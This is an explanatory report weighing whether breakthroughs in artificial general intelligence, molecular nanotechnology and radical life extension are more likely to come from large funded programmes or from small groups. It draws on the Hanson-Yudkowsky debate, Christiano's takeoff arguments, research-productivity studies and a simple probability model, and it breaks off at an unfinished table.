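# Where breakthroughs in AI, nanotechnology and life extension will come from: funded institutions or small groups

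## The question, the three technologies and the terms

Transhumanism is an intellectual and cultural movement whose members want to use science and technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing. In 1990 the philosopher Max More defined it as philosophies of life that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form". *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprints this early definition. The movement grew out of Enlightenment humanism. Humanists mostly looked to education and culture to improve people, and transhumanists want to change human biology as well.

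Much of the movement's writing about the future concerns artificial general intelligence, molecular nanotechnology and radical life extension. Writers who expect all three disagree about where they will come from. Some expect large programmes at companies, universities and state agencies to develop them through steady work. Others expect sudden breakthroughs by a few people with the right idea, perhaps while the large programmes are working on something else. Each view combines several claims, and a reader can consistently accept some from each.

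### The three technologies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Writers use different thresholds. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, equates AGI with human-level AI. Bostrom (2003), in a question-and-answer list for the World Transhumanist Association, writes instead about superintelligence, an intellect that radically outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. A system could reach human level years before it became superintelligent.

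Molecular nanotechnology means making products by using molecular machines to place atoms or molecules at chosen positions. Success would be a working "assembler", the device central to K. Eric Drexler's books on the subject. An assembler is a molecular machine that could build almost any chemically stable structure from a design, including a copy of itself. The word "nanotechnology" now covers most work at 1 to 100 nanometres, nearly all of it unrelated to assemblers. Moving atoms is not enough to count as success. In 1989 two IBM physicists arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell "IBM", which showed that they could control the atoms' positions, but they did not manufacture a product.

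Life extension is medicine that lengthens healthy life by slowing or reversing ageing. A cure for one cancer would not qualify. Campaigners such as the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey want a radical version that would repeatedly repair the body's accumulated damage, with no fixed upper limit on lifespan. Success would be slow to confirm, because a trial that measures how long people live takes decades.

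A transhumanist need not be committed to any of the three. More's list of relevant fields also includes neuroscience, materials science and genetic engineering, and *What is Transhumanism?* (Bostrom, 1998) lists space colonisation and mood-improving drugs alongside superintelligent machines. The three are linked because each might supply the means to another. Bostrom expects mature nanotechnology to provide machines that enter a cell and repair most kinds of damage, and he allows that stopping ageing may require nanotechnology. He also expects it to provide compact computers that perform at least 10²¹ operations a second. He reports estimates for the human brain of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ instructions a second or more, so even on the 10¹⁷ figure such a computer would have roughly ten thousand times the capacity of a brain.

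AI could in turn advance nanotechnology and life extension. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine would take over scientific research, which would include research on assemblers and ageing. Eth describes three routes to AGI: building it from the ground up, basing it loosely on the brain, or copying a brain into software. He stresses the importance of nanoscale neural probes, which are small enough to study brain tissue in very fine detail. According to *The Singularity Is Far*, a sceptical review of *The Singularity Is Near* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Kurzweil predicts that by about 2045 advances in AI, neuroscience and nanotechnology will together let people transcend their biology.

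These links complicate the question of who will succeed. If an AI system designs the first assembler, and the assembler then builds the machines that repair ageing cells, one group may end up with the credit for all three. Anyone who treats the technologies as separate tests of the same theory has to check whether they developed independently.

### Who, how and at what stage

The dispute is easiest to see in AI. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a 2013 essay from the rationalist forum LessWrong, disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit. Yudkowsky seemed to believe that an organisation of MIRI's size could reach human-level AI before Google or the US Department of Defense. The essay attributes this belief to a bias towards crediting progress to lone geniuses, which it says arose because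 one person often did make the important advance in small prehistoric bands. This may well be right about how people tell stories, but it does not settle whether any particular technology needs a large staff.

This report asks which of two kinds of research body will make the breakthroughs. An institutional programme is research by a company, university, state agency or large foundation with a lasting budget and many staff. A small group is one person or a few dozen at most, with little money by the standards of the field, who choose their own direction. Who ought to control the result is a separate question, because a company could end up owning a small group's invention, or a public agency could give away what a large programme produced. Some transhumanists consider the question of control more urgent. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, an address to a London conference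 in September, Hughes (2026) asked whether "corporate monarchs" or democratic movements would direct AI, biotechnology and robotics.

*How* the breakthrough arrives is a question about a trend. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looks for discontinuities, which are jumps in a measured technological trend, sized by how many years of earlier progress each one equals. If a measure had been rising by one unit every ten years and a new device added twelve units at once, the jump would equal 120 years of progress. When the project offered the public rewards for examples, Discover magazine reported that a jump of more than 10 years might count as moderate and one of more than 100 as large.

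Nothing in these definitions pairs institutions with slow progress or small groups with jumps. History supplies an example of every combination.

| | Gradual progress | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutional programme** | Microchips. Intel and other chip makers doubled computing power roughly every two years for decades. | Nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project, with over 100,000 people, produced a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power per kilogram. |
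| **Small group** | Early liquid-fuelled rockets. Robert Goddard and a handful of assistants went from a flight of 41 feet in 1926 to well over a mile by 1935. | High-temperature superconductors. In 1986 two researchers, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, found a new family of materials, and within about a year the record temperature had risen roughly fourfold. |

Whether the bomb was a jump depends on what one measures. The figure of 7,000 years, from AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*, is for power per kilogram. The project found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, because early bombs were so expensive. Bednorz and Müller fit the description of a small group because there were two of them, working cheaply on materials of their own choosing, but IBM paid their salaries and provided their laboratory.

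The cause of a jump also matters to the dispute. AI Impacts' *The Biggest Technological Leaps* asks whether jumps usually follow from a huge insight, the discovery of a new natural phenomenon, or someone finally paying a large upfront cost. A small group can have an insight or discover a phenomenon, but it can hardly pay a large upfront cost, so jumps of that sort favour institutions. Showing that AGI will arrive abruptly is therefore not enough to show that outsiders will build it.

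"Breakthrough" can also refer to different *stages* of a technology, and writers often don't say which they mean. A new technology has to pass through at least three: somebody finds the idea, somebody makes it work, and somebody supplies it widely. The essay on lone geniuses cites the philosopher Saul Kripke's remark that he often met people who thought Einstein invented the atom bomb. Einstein published the equivalence of mass and energy in 1905, but physicists needed much more basic science before anyone could conceive of the Manhattan Project, which then needed 100,000 people. A young man working alone found the starting idea, and the American state made the bomb work.

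The gap between the stages will differ by technology. In biotechnology, Bostrom notes, going from proof of concept to a successful commercial product usually takes ten years, even when the early promise holds up. A treatment for ageing would take at least that long, and a small group could rarely pay for the trials. An assembler could copy itself, so Bostrom expects its products to cost little more to make than firewood or potatoes, and whoever built the first one might soon be able to supply the world. AGI falls somewhere between, because anyone can copy software at almost no cost, but running it for millions of users takes many computers.

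### Money and freedom of direction

A good part of the argument for small groups is about who chooses the direction of research and how soon they must justify it, more than about size. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky said that AI needs bright researchers who can work on the problem itself, rather than researchers who must choose work that yields a progress report in two years to reassure the official who approved the grant. He was scornful of large government projects to build AI, but he added that when governments fund long-term research, it works. A rich laboratory that left its staff alone for ten years would therefore meet his conditions better than a poor group whose only donor picked its topics.

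Researchers can have plenty of money without the freedom to choose a direction, or the freedom without much money. Bednorz and Müller had the freedom, at a company that also had plenty of money. In 2002 the US federal government spent more than $600 million on its national nanotechnology initiative, but by Bostrom's account only a small part went to work directly relevant to assemblers, the direction transhumanists wanted. That budget therefore doesn't show that assemblers are beyond the reach of well-funded research.

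Some people deny that freedom matters so much. Luke Muehlhauser ran a small group, MIRI, at the time, but he replied to the essay that the easiest path to AGI might be to throw researchers and computing power at the problem. He thought that Google, China or the US National Security Agency might well succeed that way with the computers of the 2040s, even without deep philosophical insight, since evolution had produced general intelligence with no insight at all. He still had some hope that a small group could get there first, because rare philosophical skill might give it a shortcut and the large organisations were not recruiting for that skill. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether scale can substitute for understanding, and they would still have disagreed if MIRI had been given Google's budget.

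### What would count as being right

Bostrom offered the general transhumanist expectation as a claim that evidence could refute. His 1998 "Technology Postulate" holds that several of the changes he listed, or others as profound, will become feasible within about seventy years, or by about 2068. He also praised Hanson's proposal for "idea futures", markets in which people bet on disputed scientific claims, such as the date of a particular breakthrough. Such a market works only if the bettors agree beforehand on what would settle the bet. Bostrom's postulate doesn't specify who will make the breakthroughs, so the terms for claims about institutions and small groups have to be defined separately.

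The institutional side is fully right about a technology if large programmes both find the ideas it needs and are the first to make it work. It is partly right if an outsider supplies an idea that the programmes would soon have found anyway. Several teams reaching the same idea at nearly the same time would be evidence that the programmes would have found it.

The small-group side makes a strong claim and a modest one. The strong claim is that a small group will make the technology work while better-funded rivals are still far behind. In *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson imagines a firm that might pull ahead this way by spending millions on a set of tools that improve one another, keeping the main improvements to itself, and using them to make its own toolmakers more productive. He is doubtful, because such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and by his count at most three in history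 have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The modest claim is that a small group will find an idea that the programmes lacked and would not soon have found, and that a programme may then develop the technology from it.

The weaker institutional claim and the modest small-group claim are similar. Under both, an outsider can have the idea and an institution can build the machine. They differ on what would have happened without the outsider. That disagreement is much narrower than the one the two camps usually have, and harder to settle.

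AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts an event as a large jump if it equals more than a century of progress at previous rates on at least one interesting measure. This rule is generous, because an invention that can be measured in ten ways has ten chances to qualify. A stricter test uses a measure that people in the field cared about before the event. Public surprise is weak evidence of a jump, because a secret project can advance steadily for years and still surprise everyone when it is announced.

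A technology that does not exist yet does not support either side. In 2003, Bostrom reported a common guess among specialists that someone would build the first assembler around 2018, give or take a decade. Nobody has built one yet. If nobody does by the end of 2028, the forecast will have failed, but the institutional theory will have failed only if some institution made a serious attempt. Likewise, the small-group theory does not fail because a small group never had the money to try its idea.

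## How many ideas are missing

A small group's chances of making a breakthrough depend heavily on how many ideas the technology still lacks. A dozen people might be the first to find one deep insight, but they will not find all of ten thousand small ones. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this number for AI, first in blog posts in late 2008 and then face to face in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

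### The case for a few deep insights

After the 2011 debate Hanson wrote down the route by which one AI project could pull far ahead, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias, his blog. The route has five steps:

1. Powerful insights into the architecture of thinking in general remain undiscovered, and people could not use them without restructuring their brains.
2. Once AI research has reached a pivotal level, one team finds such an insight and builds an AI around it.
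3. That AI finds further insights more efficiently than all the other teams put together, although those teams share their results.
4. It restructures itself around each new insight and so gets better at finding the next.
5. Starting with almost no knowledge, it knows more after a few weeks than the rest of the world combined.

The leading team would have to outpace all its followers combined, because they pool what they find. Hanson also leaves out software's ordinary advantages over brains, such as the ability to modify its own code, because every competing team would have them.

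None of the steps is about the size of the team. Neither was the motion for the 2011 debate, that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. A company with ten thousand engineers could be the first mover. To argue that a small project could be first, Yudkowsky also has to assume that a few gifted people are about as likely as a large organisation to have the insight.

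Yudkowsky gave six reasons to think that powerful insights remain undiscovered. The list comes from Hanson's summary, so Yudkowsky might have put some of them more strongly. The most interesting ones are about chimpanzees. Humans completely dominate their closest relatives, and no chimpanzee could work as a scientist, which suggests that a change in brain design can make an enormous difference. Hanson attributes the difference to culture. He argues that language let humans pass on what they learned precisely, and that their free hands and wide ranges gave them more use for what they learned. In his view, culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and large ones afterwards. Chimpanzees fail at even simple human jobs, but he points out that most animals refuse to take orders, however clever they are.

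This reply removes the need for a deep insight, but it still allows one competitor to pull far ahead, because in Hanson's account one species crossed a threshold and left the others behind. He adds that chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor complement them, whereas latecomers to farming and industry still made big gains. The dispute about AI therefore depends largely on whether rival teams can copy the leader. If they can, AI development should look more like the spread of farming than the rise of humans.

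Human mental abilities have a strong common factor, which IQ tests measure, and people make many specific errors in reasoning. Yudkowsky took both facts as further signs that better designs exist. Hanson replied that the common factor could come from able people marrying one another or from some general feature of brain chemistry, and that any mind must give up some accuracy to save time and resources. Both facts fit either view, so they are only weak evidence.

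Yudkowsky also pointed to the invention of science, which allowed progress in many fields at once. Hanson answered that science required a large enough community in regular communication, not a change in brains. Yudkowsky's remaining reason was that researchers who aim at AGI concentrate on architecture. Hanson thought this was weak evidence, because those researchers were a small community and the vast majority of AI researchers were collecting small insights. He conceded that universities discourage the large team projects needed to combine these insights, since a small change to a large project is hard to publish.

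### The case for many small ones

Hanson expected AI to develop as earlier technologies had. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with the path from mechanical gears to the steam engine to the railway. Different people made these inventions over decades or centuries, and each invention gave later inventors something to build on.

Hanson's best historical case is the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Under the UberTool plan, a firm pulls ahead by using its own tools to improve its tools, and Engelbart came closer to trying this than anyone else Hanson knew of. He proposed using computers this way in 1962, then led a skilled team that worked on it for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed.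 Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

The example is hard to interpret because the team lost its funding, and nobody knows what another ten years of money would have produced. But the budget cuts don't explain Hanson's second observation, that while the team was still at work, its tools did not seem to make it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project lacked a quality he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. On this reasoning, a better mouse saves a researcher a little time without improving the researcher's mind, while an AI that improves its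 own design has a better mind for the next attempt. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs should have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools, and neither man had an example of an AI improving itself.

In 2011 Hanson gave five reasons to think that powerful architectural insights are rare. The best-researched reason is that, according to the literature on innovation, most value comes from many small innovations, and the rare ones with wide scope usually require many small supporting ones. Intelligence has extremely wide scope. This is good evidence about where value comes from, but weaker evidence about whether a technology depends on a single idea that is hard to find. Aircraft owe most of their usefulness to a century of small improvements, but they would still be useless without a way to control them in the air.

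Hanson drew another reason from the long history of economic growth. Whatever first set humans apart made the population they could support grow faster, but did not immediately make it larger. He saw the same pattern in the farming and industrial revolutions, and inferred that these changes worked mainly by spreading innovations further and faster. He also cited older AI researchers' view that new architectures nearly always rearrange old ones. That is weak support, because researchers who had not yet found a missing idea would probably report the same thing.

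Hanson then argued against Yudkowsky using Yudkowsky's own favourite example, Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Doug Lenat. Yudkowsky admired its architecture, but Lenat himself concluded from the program that the main obstacle was knowledge, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Lenat then built Cyc, which held a large store of knowledge. Yudkowsky dismissed nearly all of it as bogus, and by 2011 Hanson allowed that Lenat might have sought too little content, or the wrong kind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc because large language models do far more without it.

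Hanson's last reason was that most successes in AI come when computers become cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He said the biggest recent successes came mostly from a better ability to combine many small contributions, citing the win by Watson, IBM's question-answering system, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig's observation that masses of data beat elegant theories. If he was right about AGI too, the number of missing deep ideas may be close to zero. The advantage would then go to those who can pay for computers and data, and small groups seldom can. Some researchers disagree, including Steven Byrnes, who thinks intelligence has a simple core that nobody has yet found.

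### A worked model

A simple illustrative model, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, helps separate how many ideas there are from who shares them.

Suppose a technology is missing a certain number of ideas, and nobody can build it without all of them. Each idea has one finder, and a searcher's chance of being that finder equals its share of all research effort. One small group has 1% of that effort.

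If everyone who finds an idea keeps it secret, the group has to find all the missing ideas itself. Its chance is 1% if one idea is missing, and 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, if three are. If everyone publishes at once, the group can take the earlier ideas from journals and has to find only the last one, so its chance is 1% whether three ideas are missing or three hundred. Thirty such groups together have a 30% chance.

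If one large programme makes the remaining 70% of the effort, secrecy hurts it much less than it hurts the small groups. With three missing ideas, the programme finds all three by itself about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), while the chance that any of the thirty groups does so is three in 100,000. The odds therefore favour the programme over all the groups combined by more than 11,000 to one under secrecy, but by only seven to three under publication. In the other 66% of cases under secrecy, the ideas are split among different searchers, so nobody can build the technology unless they trade.

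In practice, rivals can rediscover a hidden idea. If the group faces a single rival with the other 99% of the effort, rediscovery raises the group's chance of being the first to have all three ideas to about one in 100,000. That is ten times higher than if rediscovery were impossible, but still a thousand times lower than under publication.

The group gains most if everyone else publishes and it does not, because it can learn the earlier ideas from others' work, then find the last one and keep it secret. Its lead lasts longer the harder that last idea is for everyone else to find. Suppose the whole field would need thirty years on average to find every missing idea, that the ideas are equally hard, and that an idea still missing next year will be no closer to discovery than it is now.

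| Missing ideas | Group's chance of finding all, everyone secretive | Group's chance of finding the last, earlier ones published | Average lead from hiding the last idea | Typical error in forecasting the finish (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 30 years | 30 years |
| 3 | One in a million | 1% | 10 years | 17 years |
| 30 | Practically zero | 1% | 1 year | 5 years |
| 300 | Practically zero | 1% | 5 weeks | 21 months |

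A longer list of missing ideas shrinks the lead because it divides the same thirty years of work into smaller pieces, and the rest of the field needs only one more piece to catch up. A five-week lead might be enough for software that is ready to run, but it would be worthless in biotechnology, where a proof of concept is usually ten years from a product.

So the strong small-group claim, that outsiders will make the technology work while richer rivals are far behind, requires a short list of missing ideas. If the list is long, small groups will almost certainly contribute something. The thirty groups together find at least one of three ideas 66% of the time, and at least one of thirty ideas more than 99.99% of the time. But when thirty ideas are missing, the rest of the field would have found each one about a year later, so finding one doesn't satisfy even the modest claim that outsiders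 find what the programmes would not soon have found.

Yudkowsky could object that the model holds each searcher's share of effort constant. If the first idea made the group a hundred times as productive, its share would rise from 1% to about 50%, and its chance of finding all three ideas in secret would rise from one in a million to one in 400. But the group gets this gain only if it makes the first discovery. Someone else makes it 99 times in 100, and if self-improvement works as Yudkowsky expected, that searcher gets the hundredfold gain instead.

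A hundredfold gain is also harder to get than it may seem. A commenter on Hanson's post guessed that the first AI researcher better than any human would produce insights at ten or a hundred times the best human's rate. At the higher rate, one machine would match a hundred excellent researchers. That would transform a group of twelve, but the group would not out-search a field of many thousands unless it could run many copies.

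Information also leaks, whatever its finders intend. In 2008, in posts he and Yudkowsky later reprinted, Hanson listed the factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when an advantage grows with each win, and it narrows when leaks and shared standards let others copy the best design. He thought leaks explained why farming and industry produced less lopsided winners than the origin of life, where one form eliminated all trace of any others. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added that leaks could decrease, because competitors who see themselves as racing to be first to a Holy Grail will share less than Engelbart did when he gave his fellow scientists the mouse. If he was right, ideas would become more secret as the technology came closer, just when small groups had most to gain from publication.

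The most doubtful assumption is that a group's chance of finding a missing idea is proportional to its effort. Rare talent could give a group with 1% of the money 10% of the chance. If the large programmes are all looking in the wrong place, their effort should not count at all.

### Kurzweil and the aggregate trend

Ray Kurzweil (2006) accepts that nobody can predict which project will succeed, but he thinks this hardly matters for the forecast because a vast number of unpredictable projects produce a predictable total. He compares technology to a gas, in which physicists can't predict the path of a single molecule but can predict the overall properties of trillions of them very precisely. He was willing to give figures years ahead for the cost of computing and of sequencing DNA, and he said his forecasts had tracked such trends accurately for twenty years.

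Losing any one contributor should therefore make little difference. The Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a host's summary of one of Kurzweil's talks, gives two of his examples. The dot-com crash did not show up on his curve of American e-commerce revenues. He also expected that strict American rules on stem-cell research would not slow the field, because researchers would work overseas or use other techniques. He had a reputation as a conservative among people who expect a technological singularity, because he predicted a "soft takeoff" rather than a sudden one.

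Kurzweil's view therefore doesn't favor either institutions or small groups, since a smooth curve could come from one company improving steadily or from a thousand people in garages with one good idea each. But his confidence does depend on the missing ideas being many and small, just as the gas is predictable because it has so many molecules and none of them matters much. In the model, when 300 small ideas are missing, the finishing date is typically within about two years of the forecast, but when only one is missing, the typical error is as long as the forecast itself. Hanson's doubts about runaway leaders also depend on there being many small ideas.

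Kurzweil's charts also mostly show things that already exist, such as transistors, memory and DNA sequencing. The price of a calculation can fall every year without bringing anyone closer to knowing how to build an assembler. A writer in Communications of the ACM points out that most trends break down over long forecast periods because they meet a limit. Transistors are approaching a few atoms across, which is too small for them to function. Kurzweil answers that a new paradigm always takes over, as the transistor did from the vacuum tube. But each new paradigm is an idea that somebody has to find, possibly a large one, so his trend itself depends on missing ideas.

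### The rising cost of a steady trend

A smooth curve can also hide a growing crowd of people working to keep it smooth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured that crowd. They treat growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is total spending on research and development divided by the wage of a scientist. The OECD explains this as the number of scientists an industry could employ if it spent its whole research budget on hiring them. An industry that spends $100 million a year on research, where scientists earn $100,000, has 1,000 effective researchers even if it employs only 400 and spends the rest on equipment. If ideas are no harder to find than before, a constant effective number of researchers should produce constant exponential growth.

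Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the analysis with three decades of company data from China and Germany and also found diminishing returns.

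Some economists dispute what the decline means. Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from its results, such as productivity growth, crop yields and life expectancy. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) instead counts patents across all private American firms with employees. Patents per research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. A 10% rise in a firm's research spending went with about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the mid-2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth did not weaken either, but the productivity growth that patents didn't account for fell. The researchers do not claim that the spending caused the extra patents, and they acknowledge that the ideas firms don't patent may have become scarce.

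Neither study settles whether large or small groups find more. In Bloom and colleagues' measure, $100 million spent by one laboratory counts the same as $100 million spread over a thousand workshops. Their result is discouraging for small groups if discoveries are roughly proportional to effort. A group that accounted for 1% of the research effort on chip density in the early 1970s would, with the same resources, account for less than 0.06% today. This applies to improving a known product, where the field already agrees on the goal, but much less to the search for an idea that would start a new line of work, where the total effort may be tiny.

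Fort and colleagues report results by size of firm. Companies with more than 10,000 workers had about 70% of breakthrough patents at both the start and the end of the period, although their share of all patents fell by roughly ten percentage points. How strongly this supports the institutional side depends on how much of the research those companies did. If they did 80% of it, smaller firms were finding more than their share of breakthroughs. Patents also record who owns an idea, not the size of the team that had it, so Bednorz and Müller, two people pursuing their own idea about superconductors, would be counted under IBM.

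Falling research productivity has at least two possible causes, and they have opposite implications for who should do the research. There may be fewer easy ideas left to find, so each further step needs more people and money. Or good ideas may remain while funders keep directing scientists towards poorer ones. Bloom and colleagues' figures would be the same in either case.

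## Whether institutions fund the right ideas

If research has become less productive because funders choose badly, a small group could do well by working on what those funders overlook. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated Yudkowsky online in September 2021, doubts that valuable ideas go unnoticed for long. He argues that when a goal is obviously worth a great deal, many people work towards it, and they try different approaches because nobody knows which is best. They take the easy gains first, so by the time the technology matters, further gains are small and expensive, and one clever idea won't put anybody far ahead.

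Christiano's argument implies that large jumps should come mainly in neglected fields, where easy gains remain. His example is the board game Go. A single programmer had done most of the work on Zen, one of the strongest early Go programs. Then DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, assigned a large team to the game, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. Christiano thinks such jumps happen when a big laboratory enters a field that individuals had been leading. So even where his argument allows for a jump, a rich institution may make it.

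He also argues that an entirely new approach, even one invented by outsiders, usually starts out worse than the old one but improves faster. In a field that people care about, investors notice this and spend heavily on the new approach well before it overtakes the old one. He gives solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. When a technology does seem to come from nowhere, he suspects a big private project that stayed quiet until it had done, say, twenty person-years of work. AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* supports part of this. It reports that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, and that the technology then improves quickly. But the writer had only noticed these patterns in passing and had not checked them rigorously.

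Christiano did not think his argument settled the matter. He thought there was perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of the kind of future Yudkowsky imagines, in which AI takes off very suddenly.

### Drawing the boundary of a field

A defender of this argument can explain away almost any counterexample by redefining the field. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, few people were working on heavier-than-air machines, but many were working on balloons and airships. The brothers' jump is unsurprising if the field was aeroplanes, which was neglected, but it is a counterexample if the field was flight, which was crowded. Similarly, if a dozen people built AGI with an unheard-of method, someone could say afterwards that the method was its own field and had been empty. Defenders make a real prediction only if they name the field beforehand.

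One way to choose the boundary is to ask what customers were paying for. Travellers wanted cheap, fast journeys. The first aeroplane, in 1903, provided neither, and it would hardly have changed a graph of the cost per mile of travel. Christiano suggests that so few people were working on aeroplanes because the machines had to get much better before they were important.

However, such a graph can obscure what matters most. The atomic bomb had an enormous effect on war, but it might look like a modest improvement in military technology when averaged over everything armies buy. Yudkowsky objected more broadly that whether some undiscovered method would produce AGI cheaply is a fact about computation, and he did not see how the history of bridges and ships could bear on it. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the same discussions, replied that bridges and AI need not be alike for the historical cases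 to show how often one innovation brings a large improvement when many people are already trying to improve something. That seems a fair use of history, though it gives only a starting probability, which knowledge of the particular technology may change.

Investors also have to be able to profit from an idea. Yudkowsky argued that in medicine, housing and aviation, regulation uses up most of the gain from a modest improvement, so investors have little reason to look for one. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it. If he is right, Christiano's argument is strongest for AI, where a company can sell a slightly better program within weeks. It is weaker for life extension, where a trial may outlast the patent, and weakest for assemblers, because most investors think they are impossible and won't compete to build them.

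### Start-ups and late inventions

Start-ups look like an obvious counterexample, because small companies regularly beat much richer ones and an investment industry depends on this. Christiano replied that start-ups making fast, unpredictable progress towards a technological goal account for a very small share of all progress. Counting only the winners is also misleading. If start-ups as a whole returned 100% a year while other companies returned 5%, the big companies would clearly be missing something, but a 10% return would look like ordinary compensation for risk.

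Many start-ups aren't small groups. A handful of people can make a hit video game, but a company that wants to build self-driving cars has to raise billions of dollars before it has anything to sell. Those companies compete largely on their ability to raise money.

Simple inventions that came late are harder for Christiano to explain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely make a sudden leap that could have happened many years earlier, but he lists some that arguably did: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, nuclear chain reactions, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has its thickest part closer to the batter's hands. Wheels are thousands of years old and luggage makers had good reason to try them, but wheeled suitcases did not reach the mass market until the 1970s.

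These examples differ in strength. Nobody had spent billions on suitcases or baseball bats, so they may have been neglected. Chain reactions could hardly have come much sooner, since physicists discovered the neutron only in 1932. Byrnes accepts this but asks whether AI might also need a piece of understanding that is still missing. Bitcoin is probably his best case, because many programmers had wanted digital money for years. Yudkowsky asked where there was an earlier cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

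Late inventions can also come from insiders. Bernard Sadow, who patented the wheeled suitcase, was an executive at a luggage company, and the physicist who designed the torpedo bat was working for the New York Yankees. The small-group theory better fits Bitcoin's anonymous inventor and Leo Szilard, who was a refugee with no permanent post when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

Byrnes adds that money does not guarantee an answer. Mathematicians could win a million-dollar prize and lasting fame by proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but they still have no proof. The proof might be short, because many elegant proofs were hard to find. A commenter on his essay replied that a short idea can need long development. He estimated that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a large language model, but researchers needed many years to get such models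 to work as well as they do. He also expected a weaker version of any new method to come first, probably combined with existing ones, which would give large programmes time to adopt it.

### The Machiavelli effect

Christiano assumes that money eventually reaches the approaches that work. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has developed several ideas in molecular nanotechnology, thinks central funding often prevents this. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, Hall asks why so many technologies people expected in the 1960s never arrived. He mostly blames regulation and public hostility to technology, but also the way governments pay for research. Thierer sets out the argument about research funding in *How To Get the Future We Were Promised*, an enthusiastic review of the book.

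Hall starts from a passage in *The Prince*. Machiavelli wrote that anyone who introduces a new order makes enemies of all who did well under the old one, and gets only lukewarm support from those who might do well under the new. Hall calls this the Machiavelli effect. In research, it means that established researchers use central funding to keep rival ideas out. The argument has five steps:

1. A government agency becomes the main source of money for a field.
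2. Its officials cannot judge the science themselves, so they rely on the field's leading researchers.
3. Those researchers owe their positions to the existing approach. A rival idea threatens their grants and reputations, and it also sounds implausible to people with their training.
4. The people who would benefit from the rival idea have gained nothing from it yet, so they defend it weakly.
5. The agency turns the idea down, and its supporters have nowhere else to apply. Younger researchers notice this and choose safer topics.

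Hall says that honest reviewers who trust their own training are enough to produce the effect, which "has nothing to do with any conspiracy". He thinks centralisation makes it worse by helping cliques and "the politically skilled" gain control of a field. His claim is about central funding in general, though the US nanotechnology programme was one of the cases he had in mind.

People resist new ideas everywhere, including in companies, so the number of independent funders matters most. Suppose every funder would reject a good but strange proposal 95% of the time. A hundred funders deciding independently would all reject it only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). The danger is therefore a single decision-maker, whether that is a government, a dominant company or a lone rich donor. A hundred funders who all consult the same few experts would be little better than one.

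Hall's evidence for the harm is weak. He points out that private developers produced refrigeration, vacuum cleaners, fertiliser and most other great household improvements before 1960, and that progress then slowed as federal spending on science grew massively. But private developers are often large, like the German chemical company BASF, which turned the university chemist Fritz Haber's process into the modern fertiliser industry. The timing is also doubtful, because federal research spending peaked as a share of the American economy in the mid-1960s and then declined.

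His example of an idea that the establishment blocked is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen in simple equipment near room temperature. "The ivory tower has a moat full of crocodiles," he writes. Google, rather than the usual agencies, later paid for a new investigation. Berlinguette and colleagues (2019) reported in *Revisiting the Cold Case of Cold Fusion* that several years of experiments had produced no evidence of the effect, so in this case the establishment seems to have blocked a mistaken idea.

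### What neglect does to a small group's chances

The earlier model of missing ideas can show how much neglect a small group needs. With one idea missing and everybody looking in the right place, a group with 1% of all research effort had a 1% chance of finding it first. Suppose instead that the institutions, with the other 99%, put only one hundredth of their effort into the right approach. That comes to 0.99% of all effort. The group puts its entire 1% there, so its chance is

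1 ÷ (1 + 0.99) ≈ 50%.

Neglecting an idea also delays its discovery for everyone. The table below is for an idea that the whole field would find in six months, on average, if everyone looked in the right place.

| Share of institutions' effort in the right approach | Group's chance of being first | Average wait until somebody finds the idea |
|---|---|---|
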